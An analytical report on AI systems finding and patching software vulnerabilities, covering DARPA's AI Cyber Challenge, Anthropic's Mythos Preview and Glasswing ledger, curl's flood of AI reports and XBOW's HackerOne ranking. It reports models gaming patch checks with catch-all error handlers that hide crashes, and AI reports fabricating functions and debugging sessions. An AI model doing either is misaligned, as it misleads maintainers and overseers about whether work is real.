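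Systems earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, but late submissions earned as little as half. They could also score by judging whether warnings from a code checker were genuine and by linking findings that belonged to the same flaw. Wrong answers reduced the score, but only slightly at first. According to Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, the scorers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were correct. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, and only 6% if half were.

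### How a cyber reasoning system works

The system first builds the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it as soon as it misuses memory or breaks certain other rules. Without them, a program can read past the end of a buffer and keep running without any visible error. The organisers also supplied harnesses, small programs that pass an input to one part of the project. These helped considerably because a researcher starting from scratch has to work out how outside data reaches the code. The only challenges that didn't count were the five that came without harnesses.

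Next, the system picks out suspicious places in the code. Analysis tools search for dangerous patterns but produce many false alarms, so a language model reads the candidates and discards the implausible ones. Theori built its whole system around a list of such candidates. An analysis tool generated thousands of them, and the model's confidence in each one helped determine which to investigate further.

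The system then needs an input that triggers the flaw. A fuzzer randomly alters inputs and keeps any that reach new code, so it gradually works deeper into the program. It is fast but gets stuck when the code requires something that random changes almost never produce, such as correctly compressed data. A language model can read the code that checks the input and write a short script to build an input that passes. If the result is only nearly correct, it still gives the fuzzer a good place to start.

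If the program crashes or a sanitizer stops it, that counts as the system's proof of a vulnerability. This standard is much lower than the one an attacker faces, because the finalists never had to build a working exploit, and many crashes can't be turned into one.

Finally, the system writes a patch. A model gets the crash report, searches the project for the relevant code and proposes a change. The system rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input again and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the system gives the model the error and the model tries again. These checks catch many bad patches but not all. For example, a model can wrap a Java program's entry point in code that catches every error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place.

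### Seven ways to use a language model

The finalists disagreed about how much of this work to give to language models. Trail of Bits, one of the competitors, wrote *AIxCC finals* (2025) before the results came out. It sorts the systems by how much they rely on models. The proof counts in the table below are each team's number of submissions multiplied by its accuracy rate, both as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

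| Team | Main use of language models | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Valid proofs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Several independent systems mixing models and fuzzers | $29,400 | $73,900 | 43 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Inputs for fuzzers, some direct proofs, patches | $21,100 | $18,500 | 28 | 219.4 |
| Theori | Agents do most of the work, with other tools as support | $11,500 | $20,300 | 34 | 210.7 |
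| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | Almost everything, with fuzzing as a fallback | $12,200 | $63,200 | 28 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Many aids to fuzzing, some direct proofs, patches | $2,900 | $54,900 | 28 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Inputs for fuzzers, patches | $1,100 | $38,700 | 41 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Inputs for fuzzers, patches | $600 | $7,100 | 1 | 9.6 |

All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain relied most heavily on AI models. Trail of Bits estimated that its models produced about 90% of its crashing inputs directly, with thousands of agents working in parallel. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzers to find flaws. It spent about $1,100 on models and still proved almost as many flaws as the winner. It finished sixth mainly because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points.

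Teams' spending on models closely tracked their final scores, but this doesn't show that the models decided the contest. A system that has crashed stops both spending and scoring, and Shellphish had configured its model budget incorrectly. The most expensive models weren't obviously the best choice. Trail of Bits deliberately avoided them, and Team Atlanta found that the small GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger models on its tasks.

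### The results and their two denominators

Together, the seven systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Accounts of the final differ on whether the teams found 77% or 86% of the planted flaws because the organisers later corrected the total. At the award ceremony, DARPA's programme manager put it at 70 (slides for Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*), which gives 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected total of 63, which raises the figures to 86% and 68%, but DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast from late September, still used 70. The corrected announcement also wrongly describes 68% as the share of *identified* flaws that teams patched. That share is 80%, and 68% is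 the share of all 63.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the competitors had found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37%, and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). A patch took two hours on average. Better models and another year of engineering presumably explain much of the improvement, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, a system had to find a crashing input itself to get credit for a patch, which hurt systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them. The final dropped that requirement and gave teams more freedom over their computing resources.

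The 54 is also a combined total across all the systems. Team Atlanta had the most proofs, with 43. *PatchIsland*, which describes the patching component of the team's winning system, reports 31 patched vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits (2025) reports finding 28 and patching 19. No human team attempted the same challenges, so nobody knows how many of the 63 flaws a group of good researchers would have found in 143 hours with the same tools.

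The teams also found flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, 12 in Java projects and six in C, though a project's maintainers had independently found one of the C flaws. The teams supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. DARPA published its count on the day of the announcement, so flaws confirmed later probably account for most of the difference.

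In DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task, a success could be a proof, a patch, a correct judgement of a warning or a set of linked findings. One flaw could therefore count several times, so the figure isn't the price of finding and fixing a flaw. It is also hard to reproduce. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on models. At $152 each, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the submission figures in Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 once duplicates are removed, or roughly $840 each. DARPA may have included duplicates (Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw) or left out some costs.

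Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found and $2,100 per flaw patched. That is cheap compared with paying an expert for weeks of work, but it excludes the cost of the two years people spent building the system.

### Reliability, and what stayed hard

Much of the ranking depended on which systems kept running. Building one Wireshark challenge required about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down the systems of both Trail of Bits and Theori. Trail of Bits stopped gaining ground after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori after the fourth. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Accuracy also affected the ranking. Theori lost 16 points for wrong submissions and finished nine points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have finished second without the penalty.

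To find out how difficult the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran simple tools on them after the contest. Ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C and four of the 23 in Java. They also gave the crashing inputs to two off-the-shelf patching agents. One correctly fixed 31 flaws and the other 33. A system that had reliably done only this would have finished in the top three. More than half of the headline result is therefore weak evidence about what language models add.

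Models helped the finalists find 22 flaws that the fuzzing runs had missed, 14 of them in Java. Reaching some of them required compressed data or encoded web addresses, which a model can construct after reading the code. However, 15 of the 22 were in the challenges that listed recent code changes, which narrowed the search.

The planted flaws don't seem to have been very subtle. curl's lead developer, in *AIxCC curl details* (2025), looked up the ones in curl and found them rather straightforward. One copied text of any length into a 64-byte buffer, and others were in the code for invented protocols. The developer hadn't studied the other projects this way and suspected that the real difficulty was telling the planted flaws from the other problems the tools reported. Flaws planted for a contest also haven't had to survive years of fuzzing and expert review, as the flaws that browser researchers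 look for have.

The finalists and the fuzzing runs all missed the same seven planted flaws. Two required several steps of encryption or scrambling, and a model's small errors added up across them. Most of the others were in a PDF library, where the fuzzers kept hitting one easily triggered hang and couldn't reach anything deeper.

Some patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong. When experts reviewed the two off-the-shelf agents' passing patches by hand, they rejected 38% and 46% of them. Even for Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, the share of incorrect patches was 16% and 21%. Some wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others changed what the program did, such as one that made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges.

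General-purpose coding agents have improved at patching flaws since the contest. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws in February 2026. The best correctly patched about 45, more than all seven finalists together had patched in the contest. The agents had an easier job, though, because the testers gave them a crashing input for every flaw. About a fifth of the best combinations' patches that passed testing were still wrong.

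### The bug hunt after the final

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix real, rather than planted, flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. This is better evidence of practical value than the contest, since the projects' own developers had missed these flaws. But it is weaker evidence of autonomy, because teams proposed which projects to examine and worked with the maintainers, and the count doesn't separate the machines' work from the people's.

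Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can now do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months, often with better results. Theori sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. But Nighswander also plays on a team that has won the DEF CON contest eight times, and can presumably judge skilled human work.

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven contest systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. After moving the winning system to a framework that runs locally, they found ten new flaws in eight projects, including three of high severity. Trail of Bits had released a laptop version of its own system, but it had to build an entirely new one for medical devices. The software in such devices usually comes only as compiled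 code, which the company says is much harder for AI to process than source code.

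## Flaws AI has found in widely used software

Outside a contest, there is no list of planted flaws to check a model's answers against, so "AI found a flaw" can mean very different things. The model may have searched a whole project, or a person may have picked out one suspicious function and asked what was wrong with it. Its answer is only a claim until it is confirmed, and confirmation by a crash, an outside expert or the software's own maintainers meets different standards. The flaws range from ones that let a stranger take over a server to ones that crash a program on a file nobody would ever open. Being first to find a flaw is also much easier in last week's code than in code that experts and fuzzers have searched for years.

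It can be unclear which AI model found a flaw. In 2026 FreeBSD, a free operating system, patched a 17-year-old flaw that let outsiders take full control of a file server. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* lists it among the discoveries of Claude Mythos Preview, but the blog flyingpenguin argues that an older Claude model had found it first. FreeBSD's advisory of 26 March credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude", without naming a model. That could refer to either one, because Anthropic's researchers were already using Mythos Preview that month.

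### The first finds

In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent built by researchers at Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite. The researchers had greatly narrowed the search by giving the agent recent code changes and asking it to look for related mistakes that the changes had left behind. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported. It had not yet reached an official release, so few people had had a chance to find it.

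During 2025, people handed over more and more of the search for flaws to AI. In May the security researcher Sean Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a new flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Heelan chose the code, ran the model on it a hundred times and sorted the real findings from the false ones by hand. That autumn a start-up, AISLE, searched curl with its own AI system and by its own count made 29 valid findings, five of which received numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws.

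### How Mythos Preview searched

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying that it had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and runs the program to test the guess. It then produces either a report of the flaw with an input that triggers it, or a statement that it found nothing.

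Each copy of the model started from a different file, because a thousand copies given the same request would keep finding the same flaw. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets data from the internet gets a 5. The copies searched the highest-rated files first. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue. People chose the projects, and outside contractors checked the most serious reports before maintainers saw them, but the search itself ran with almost no human direction.

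Anthropic concentrated on memory flaws, partly because they are easy to confirm. Sanitizers detect them automatically, which rules out bugs the model has made up. The researchers sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real. Logic errors are harder to confirm. A program that lets the wrong person read a file still runs normally, so confirming the flaw requires knowing who was meant to have access.

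The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in code that tracks which parts of a data stream have arrived. The code lacked a range check, which did no harm in ordinary use. A second mistake could cause damage only if one number was both below a certain limit and above a higher one, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. But computer integers wrap around like the digits of an odometer, and without the range check, an attacker could send a number extreme enough to meet both conditions. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way. To find the flaw, the model had to notice two mistakes that look harmless separately and see that an attacker could combine them.

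The thousand or so runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, though Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. If "several dozen" means about 40, the search cost about $500 per finding, not counting the cost of checking them.

Outsiders could verify little of this in April because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published hashes, which are short fingerprints of its reports that don't reveal their contents. A hash shows that a report existed by a certain date, but not that it was right. Many details have come out since, and by November Anthropic (2026) listed published flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, OpenSSL, nginx, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice, among others. Some are far worse than the OpenBSD crash. One in wolfSSL,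 a cryptography library in billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that shows a bank's website is genuine. The claim about "every major operating system" is harder to check because the public list covers only open-source software, which leaves out Windows.

### What a flaw's age says about skill

These discoveries are better evidence than many benchmark scores in one respect: contamination can't explain them, because nobody had described the flaws before.

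The ages of these flaws are weaker evidence than they seem. A flaw's age is how long it went unreported, and nobody knows how much of that time skilled people spent reading the code. FFmpeg, a library that much of the internet uses to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. But the flaw appears only when a single video frame is cut into tens of thousands of pieces, and real video uses a handful. These tools, called fuzzers, make random changes to ordinary files, which will almost never produce such a frame. The five million runs are therefore weak evidence of how hard the flaw was for people to find. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working exploit.

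A person could presumably have found either flaw if told which hundred lines to read. The model's advantage may be that it will read every file in a project equally carefully for $20 a run, which no expert would agree to do. That is valuable to defenders and attackers, but it is different from finding flaws that the best researchers can't. Mozilla, whose developers have worked with very good browser researchers for decades, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but noted that it found no new classes of flaw. The obvious test would be to give a team of such researchers the same code and budget, but nobody seems to have done so.

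### A better model or a bigger search?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, found a clear jump in building exploits but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly published high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but far more searching was also going on, because Anthropic had just promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

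One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to holding the effort constant. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds. Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many, although a run of the newer model may cost more and many crashes aren't security flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. If the model is only about twice as productive per run, much of Mozilla's increase probably came from searching harder. But the better model's advantage may be larger on a difficult target like Firefox, so this isn't conclusive.

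Epoch AI also relied on curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities there, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find. That may be true, but Mythos Preview missed many flaws in curl that other AI systems and people later found. Less than two weeks after the review, curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. AISLE (2026) had found six of them, including one that had been in the code for over 25 years, so it was there when Mythos Preview examined it. By AISLE's count, researchers using Anthropic's models found just one of the 18.

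AISLE had earlier raised a different objection, that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But those tests gave the models the relevant code, so someone had already done most of the search. Suppose a small model always recognises a serious flaw but also wrongly flags 2% of sound functions. It would get a perfect score if shown only the flawed function, but in a project with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, it would also raise about 200 false alarms. A fairer test would at least include the patched function, to see whether the model still calls it flawed.

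AISLE credits the software around the models more than the models themselves. The curl results support that position much better, because there its system had to do the searching too. AISLE has a motive to make this claim because it sells that software, but the 25-year-old flaw is real.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview might be comparable to an elite researcher at finding flaws. It also concluded that earlier models were already very good, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Those improvements would still help considerably in practice, since checking the reports soon became the slowest part of the work.

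### Project Glasswing and its ledger

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report, states that by May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model considered high-severity or critical. The network company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Partners mostly fix their own products quietly, so outsiders can't check these numbers.

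Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects are easier to follow, because it publishes a running count and a ledger of hashes. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
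| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion that a model produced, before anyone checked it. It is therefore wrong to call all 37,966 candidates "vulnerabilities found." The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but the rate for the rest is unknown, because they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first.

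The harshest public critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 5,276 findings in the ledger, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers and not yet reported 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's count of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, and its count of fixes by only 15.

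Part of this criticism rests on a misreading. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws, and that the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure includes flaws the partners fixed in their own products. The ledger's 1,654 "duplicates" are findings that repeat others of Anthropic's own, though Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic, which had already sent many of them to maintainers.

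Even with the higher figure, maintainers had patched only 12% of what Anthropic reported. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 high-severity and critical flaws it had reported, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. KIberblick, a German site that runs its own small AI search for flaws, checks every finding before reporting it and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120. A low fix rate suggests that many of the findings weren't urgent, but it doesn't show that a model is bad at finding flaws, since the rate also depends on how much time volunteers have and whether they think a flaw is worth fixing.

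Human reviewers often judge flaws to be less serious than the model does. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In a larger sample in May, reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that serious. Maintainers were stricter still in a comparison cited by KIberblick, rating 51.3% of flaws high or critical where Claude had rated 91.5% that way.

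### What maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was getting three or four vulnerability reports a week, and that only a small fraction were valid. Many of the AI-written ones were worthless. His slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include a report of a flaw in a function that didn't exist, backed by an invented debugging session. Volunteers had to spend time disproving each such report, and curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

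The reports then improved remarkably fast. Stenberg's blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to around March 2026, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports had practically disappeared. All of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI, and most described a real problem. They often included a working demonstration, which used to be a difficult part of a human researcher's job. The models were still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though Stenberg adds that human reporters are too.

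Good reports take longer to deal with than bad ones. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that about ten arrived each day during one stretch in October, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Every key maintainer felt overloaded, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), so the curl project decided to handle all low-severity and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone could help.

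Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up either. The company said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had managed to review only about 6,000 of its candidate vulnerabilities, and it offered to send projects reports directly from its strongest models. curl signed up, and on 5 November it received one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The model had rated one medium and the rest low.

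Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one was backwards: the suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. (VulnCheck's article, written before the maintainers had finished, had 19 of the first 34 as not vulnerabilities.)

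So the precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real defect counts. The second figure is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed, and the two probably measure much the same thing. Those firms check whether a problem is real, and Anthropic counts it as valid even if the maintainer will never fix it. A maintainer also considers whether it could harm anyone. The 11% is somewhat harsh, because curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, and few projects have had as much scrutiny. Still, 80% of this batch were mere bugs, compared with about 43% of ordinary reports to curl earlier in the year.

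Maintainers can supply some of the missing judgement. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, scanned its code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It gave Mythos 5 each project's threat model, a statement of which attacks the software is supposed to withstand. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the scans found critical vulnerabilities with few false alarms, and the threat models kept Mythos 5 from reporting deliberate design decisions as flaws. An experienced human researcher would normally work out much of a project's threat model without being told.

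### More flaws on record, and the few that attackers use

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Garrity could trace only 442 of the 93,450 CVEs published by 9 November to Anthropic, about 0.5%, though advisories don't always credit the finder or the tool.

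The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so a doubling of the total means about twice as many exploited flaws. At that share, 100,000 recorded flaws include about 1,400 that attackers have used, compared with about 700 among 50,000. The steady share therefore doesn't show that AI is mostly finding flaws that don't matter. Even a falling share wouldn't prove that the new flaws were trivial, because nobody exploits a dangerous flaw if a defender finds it first and users install the patch.

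Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found, compared with about six expected from the exploitation rate for flaws in general. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence that the flaws are less useful to attackers or that maintainers patched them in time. One of the two was in Ghost, a system for running online publications, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Though much less subtle than the OpenBSD flaw, it was far more useful for stealing data.

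## Bug-bounty rankings and penetration tests beside professionals

curl's maintainers decide for themselves which reports describe a real vulnerability. Bug-bounty platforms collect thousands of such decisions from many organisations and turn them into a ranking of hunters. In June 2025 an automated system built by XBOW reached first place in the United States on HackerOne, one of the largest of these platforms. No machine had done this before, and because thousands of people compete there, it looked like strong evidence that AI had caught up with human bounty hunters.

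### What earns points on HackerOne

HackerOne ranks hunters by reputation points, under rules set out in HackerOne's *Reputation*. A hunter gains 7 points for each report an organisation accepts as valid, loses 5 for one that doesn't apply and loses 10 for spam. A report the organisation considers informative doesn't change the score. A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. A $300 bounty from an organisation that usually pays $100 can therefore earn 50 points, compared with 10 for a $3,000 bounty from one that usually pays $10,000.

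Neither the size of the bounty nor the difficulty of the flaw counts directly toward a hunter's points. A hunter who spends a month on one flaw and wins a top bounty gets 57 points, while one who has nine simple reports accepted without payment gets 63.

HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation* that the quantity of a hunter's reports sometimes obscured their quality in the hunter's point total, and it introduced two averages. Signal is a hunter's average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average per bounty, from 0 to 50.

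### XBOW against five testers

XBOW had already compared its system with human testers in August 2024, as De Moor (2024) describes in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*. The company paid several penetration-testing firms to write 104 web challenges, each with a flag to capture. The challenges were new, so no model could have seen the solutions. Five testers from leading firms had 40 hours to solve as many as they could. XBOW's system solved 85% in 28 minutes. The best of the five, Federico Muttis, a principal tester with over 20 years of experience, solved the same number. A staff tester, one grade lower, solved 59%.

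Muttis solved more of the hardest challenges than XBOW did, and XBOW made up the difference on the easy and medium ones. Since Muttis could solve harder challenges, the easier ones Muttis missed were presumably missed mostly for lack of time. Forty hours for 104 challenges is only 23 minutes each. The test is therefore good evidence that XBOW was much faster at ordinary web flaws, but weak evidence that it was as skilled as Muttis. The company behind XBOW also commissioned the challenges, which covered the common types of web flaw that its product looks for.

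### A thousand reports

XBOW then took its system to HackerOne, where the targets were companies' live websites and it had no access to their source code. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the status of its reports at the time of the announcement:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved (accepted and fixed) | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted, not fixed) | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
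| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

These add up to 1,044, slightly fewer than the "nearly 1,060" that XBOW says it submitted. Organisations had decided on 886 and accepted 433, or 49%. Most of the duplicates were presumably real flaws that someone else had reported first, and counting them raises the share to 72%. That is respectable for an automated tool, but it contradicts XBOW's statement in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission.

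XBOW gives severity ratings only for the last 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so about two thirds were medium or low. It says the programme owners assigned these ratings. But the ratings cover 885 reports, and the owners had accepted only 433 in total, so at least half of the 885 were not accepted flaws. Some of the 54 reports rated critical may therefore not be confirmed vulnerabilities.

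### Checking with ordinary code

A language model can describe a flaw convincingly even if the flaw doesn't exist, as curl's volunteers had learned. XBOW therefore built automatic checks, which it calls validators, that have to confirm a finding before anyone reports it. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, the validator opens the page in a real browser and checks whether the script runs.

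In a talk, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, gave "lots of good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Some of XBOW's validators do use a language model, though, according to the company's own post. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop for *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the false-alarm rate is between zero and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

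Validators don't test whether an organisation cares about a finding, though. Many of the 209 XBOW reports classed as "informative" described real behaviour that the programme's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. The same problem later appeared at curl.

XBOW calls its findings fully automated, which is fair for the search and exploitation, but its staff did a lot of work before and after those steps. HackerOne listed far more targets than the system could attack, so staff built software that scored websites by how promising they looked and grouped near-identical copies. They also corrected the models' reading of each programme's rules by hand, though one programme that banned automatic scanners still expelled XBOW. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers adjusted the system. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires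 for automated tools.

### Easy targets?

The most common criticism was that XBOW had earned its points in programmes that few experts work on. Many organisations on HackerOne run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but generally don't pay for them, so professional bug hunters tend to avoid them. XBOW's own figures support the criticism. The company says that most of its 303 triaged reports, which make up 70% of all its accepted reports, came from such programmes.

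In an online discussion of the announcement *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, one commenter looked up XBOW's record with two companies. Walt Disney had accepted 22 of the 24 reports it had closed, and AT&T 3 of 43. According to another commenter, Disney pays nothing and AT&T pays up to $5,000. The difference would make sense if human hunters had already found the easy flaws at companies that pay. However, AT&T's rules also exclude many more kinds of report than Disney's, and two companies are a tiny sample.

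*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), written by a former security researcher who is building a competing company, says that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since opening its account in February 2024. That is under $93 per accepted report, even if organisations accepted no more reports after June 2025. The post also cites a colleague's estimate that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting, one of the easiest flaws to find and confirm automatically.

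Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that AI hacking tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He put XBOW's score at around 17, presumably on the Impact scale. A bounty slightly below a programme's average earns 15 points and one above it earns at least 25, so XBOW's paid findings were worth roughly what those programmes usually pay. He thought AI would struggle most with loopholes in a business process, where every step works as programmed but an attacker combines the steps in a way the owner never intended.

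De Moor rejected the description of XBOW's findings as shallow and promised to publish harder examples. XBOW had already pointed to a previously unknown flaw in a widely used VPN product from Palo Alto Networks, which affected more than 2,000 machines. This is good evidence that the system could find more than trivial flaws, though we can't infer much from it about the typical report. De Moor didn't dispute that the system cost more to run than it had earned.

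In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (August 2025) announced that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would stop competing. The company turned to testing customers' software before release and kept using HackerOne to try out experimental features. Waisman considered it proven that AI could perform at the highest level of security research. The ranking doesn't support that, because it didn't measure how hard the flaws were. It does support the more modest but commercially important claim that a machine could find ordinary web flaws on a scale no individual could match.

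### Bounty programmes in 2026

According to *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, individual hunters still topped the rankings in early 2026, and they were mostly the same people as before. Many of them used AI, but the author's impression was that they did most of the difficult work themselves. Their high rank is weaker evidence of human superiority than it seems, because XBOW had stopped competing and HackerOne had begun to rank companies separately from individuals. A company's automated system could therefore no longer displace a person on the individual list.

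Later builders of such systems found, as XBOW had, that a good model was not enough. One team reported that most of the effort on its bounty-hunting agent went into selecting targets, staying logged in, keeping track of earlier work and trying to disprove findings (summarised in PentesterLab, 2026).

The more immediate change was the number of reports. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) describes a record number at HackerOne in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. Another platform, HackenProof, was handling 70% of its submissions without a human. In July, GitHub split its bounty scheme into a public and a private one, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). Apple limited open reports after unchecked AI findings filled its queue, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps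 Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026).

Ending bug-bounty payments doesn't necessarily reduce the number of reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that curl received no fewer after it stopped paying.

Other projects filter hunters by track record. Node.js' *HackerOne Signal Requirement* requires established hunters to have a Signal of at least 1.0 and lets newcomers send a limited number of reports. This threshold is low. A valid report scores 7 and an inapplicable one scores −5, so a hunter with equal numbers of each averages exactly 1.0. The rule mainly keeps out people who forward whatever a model outputs.

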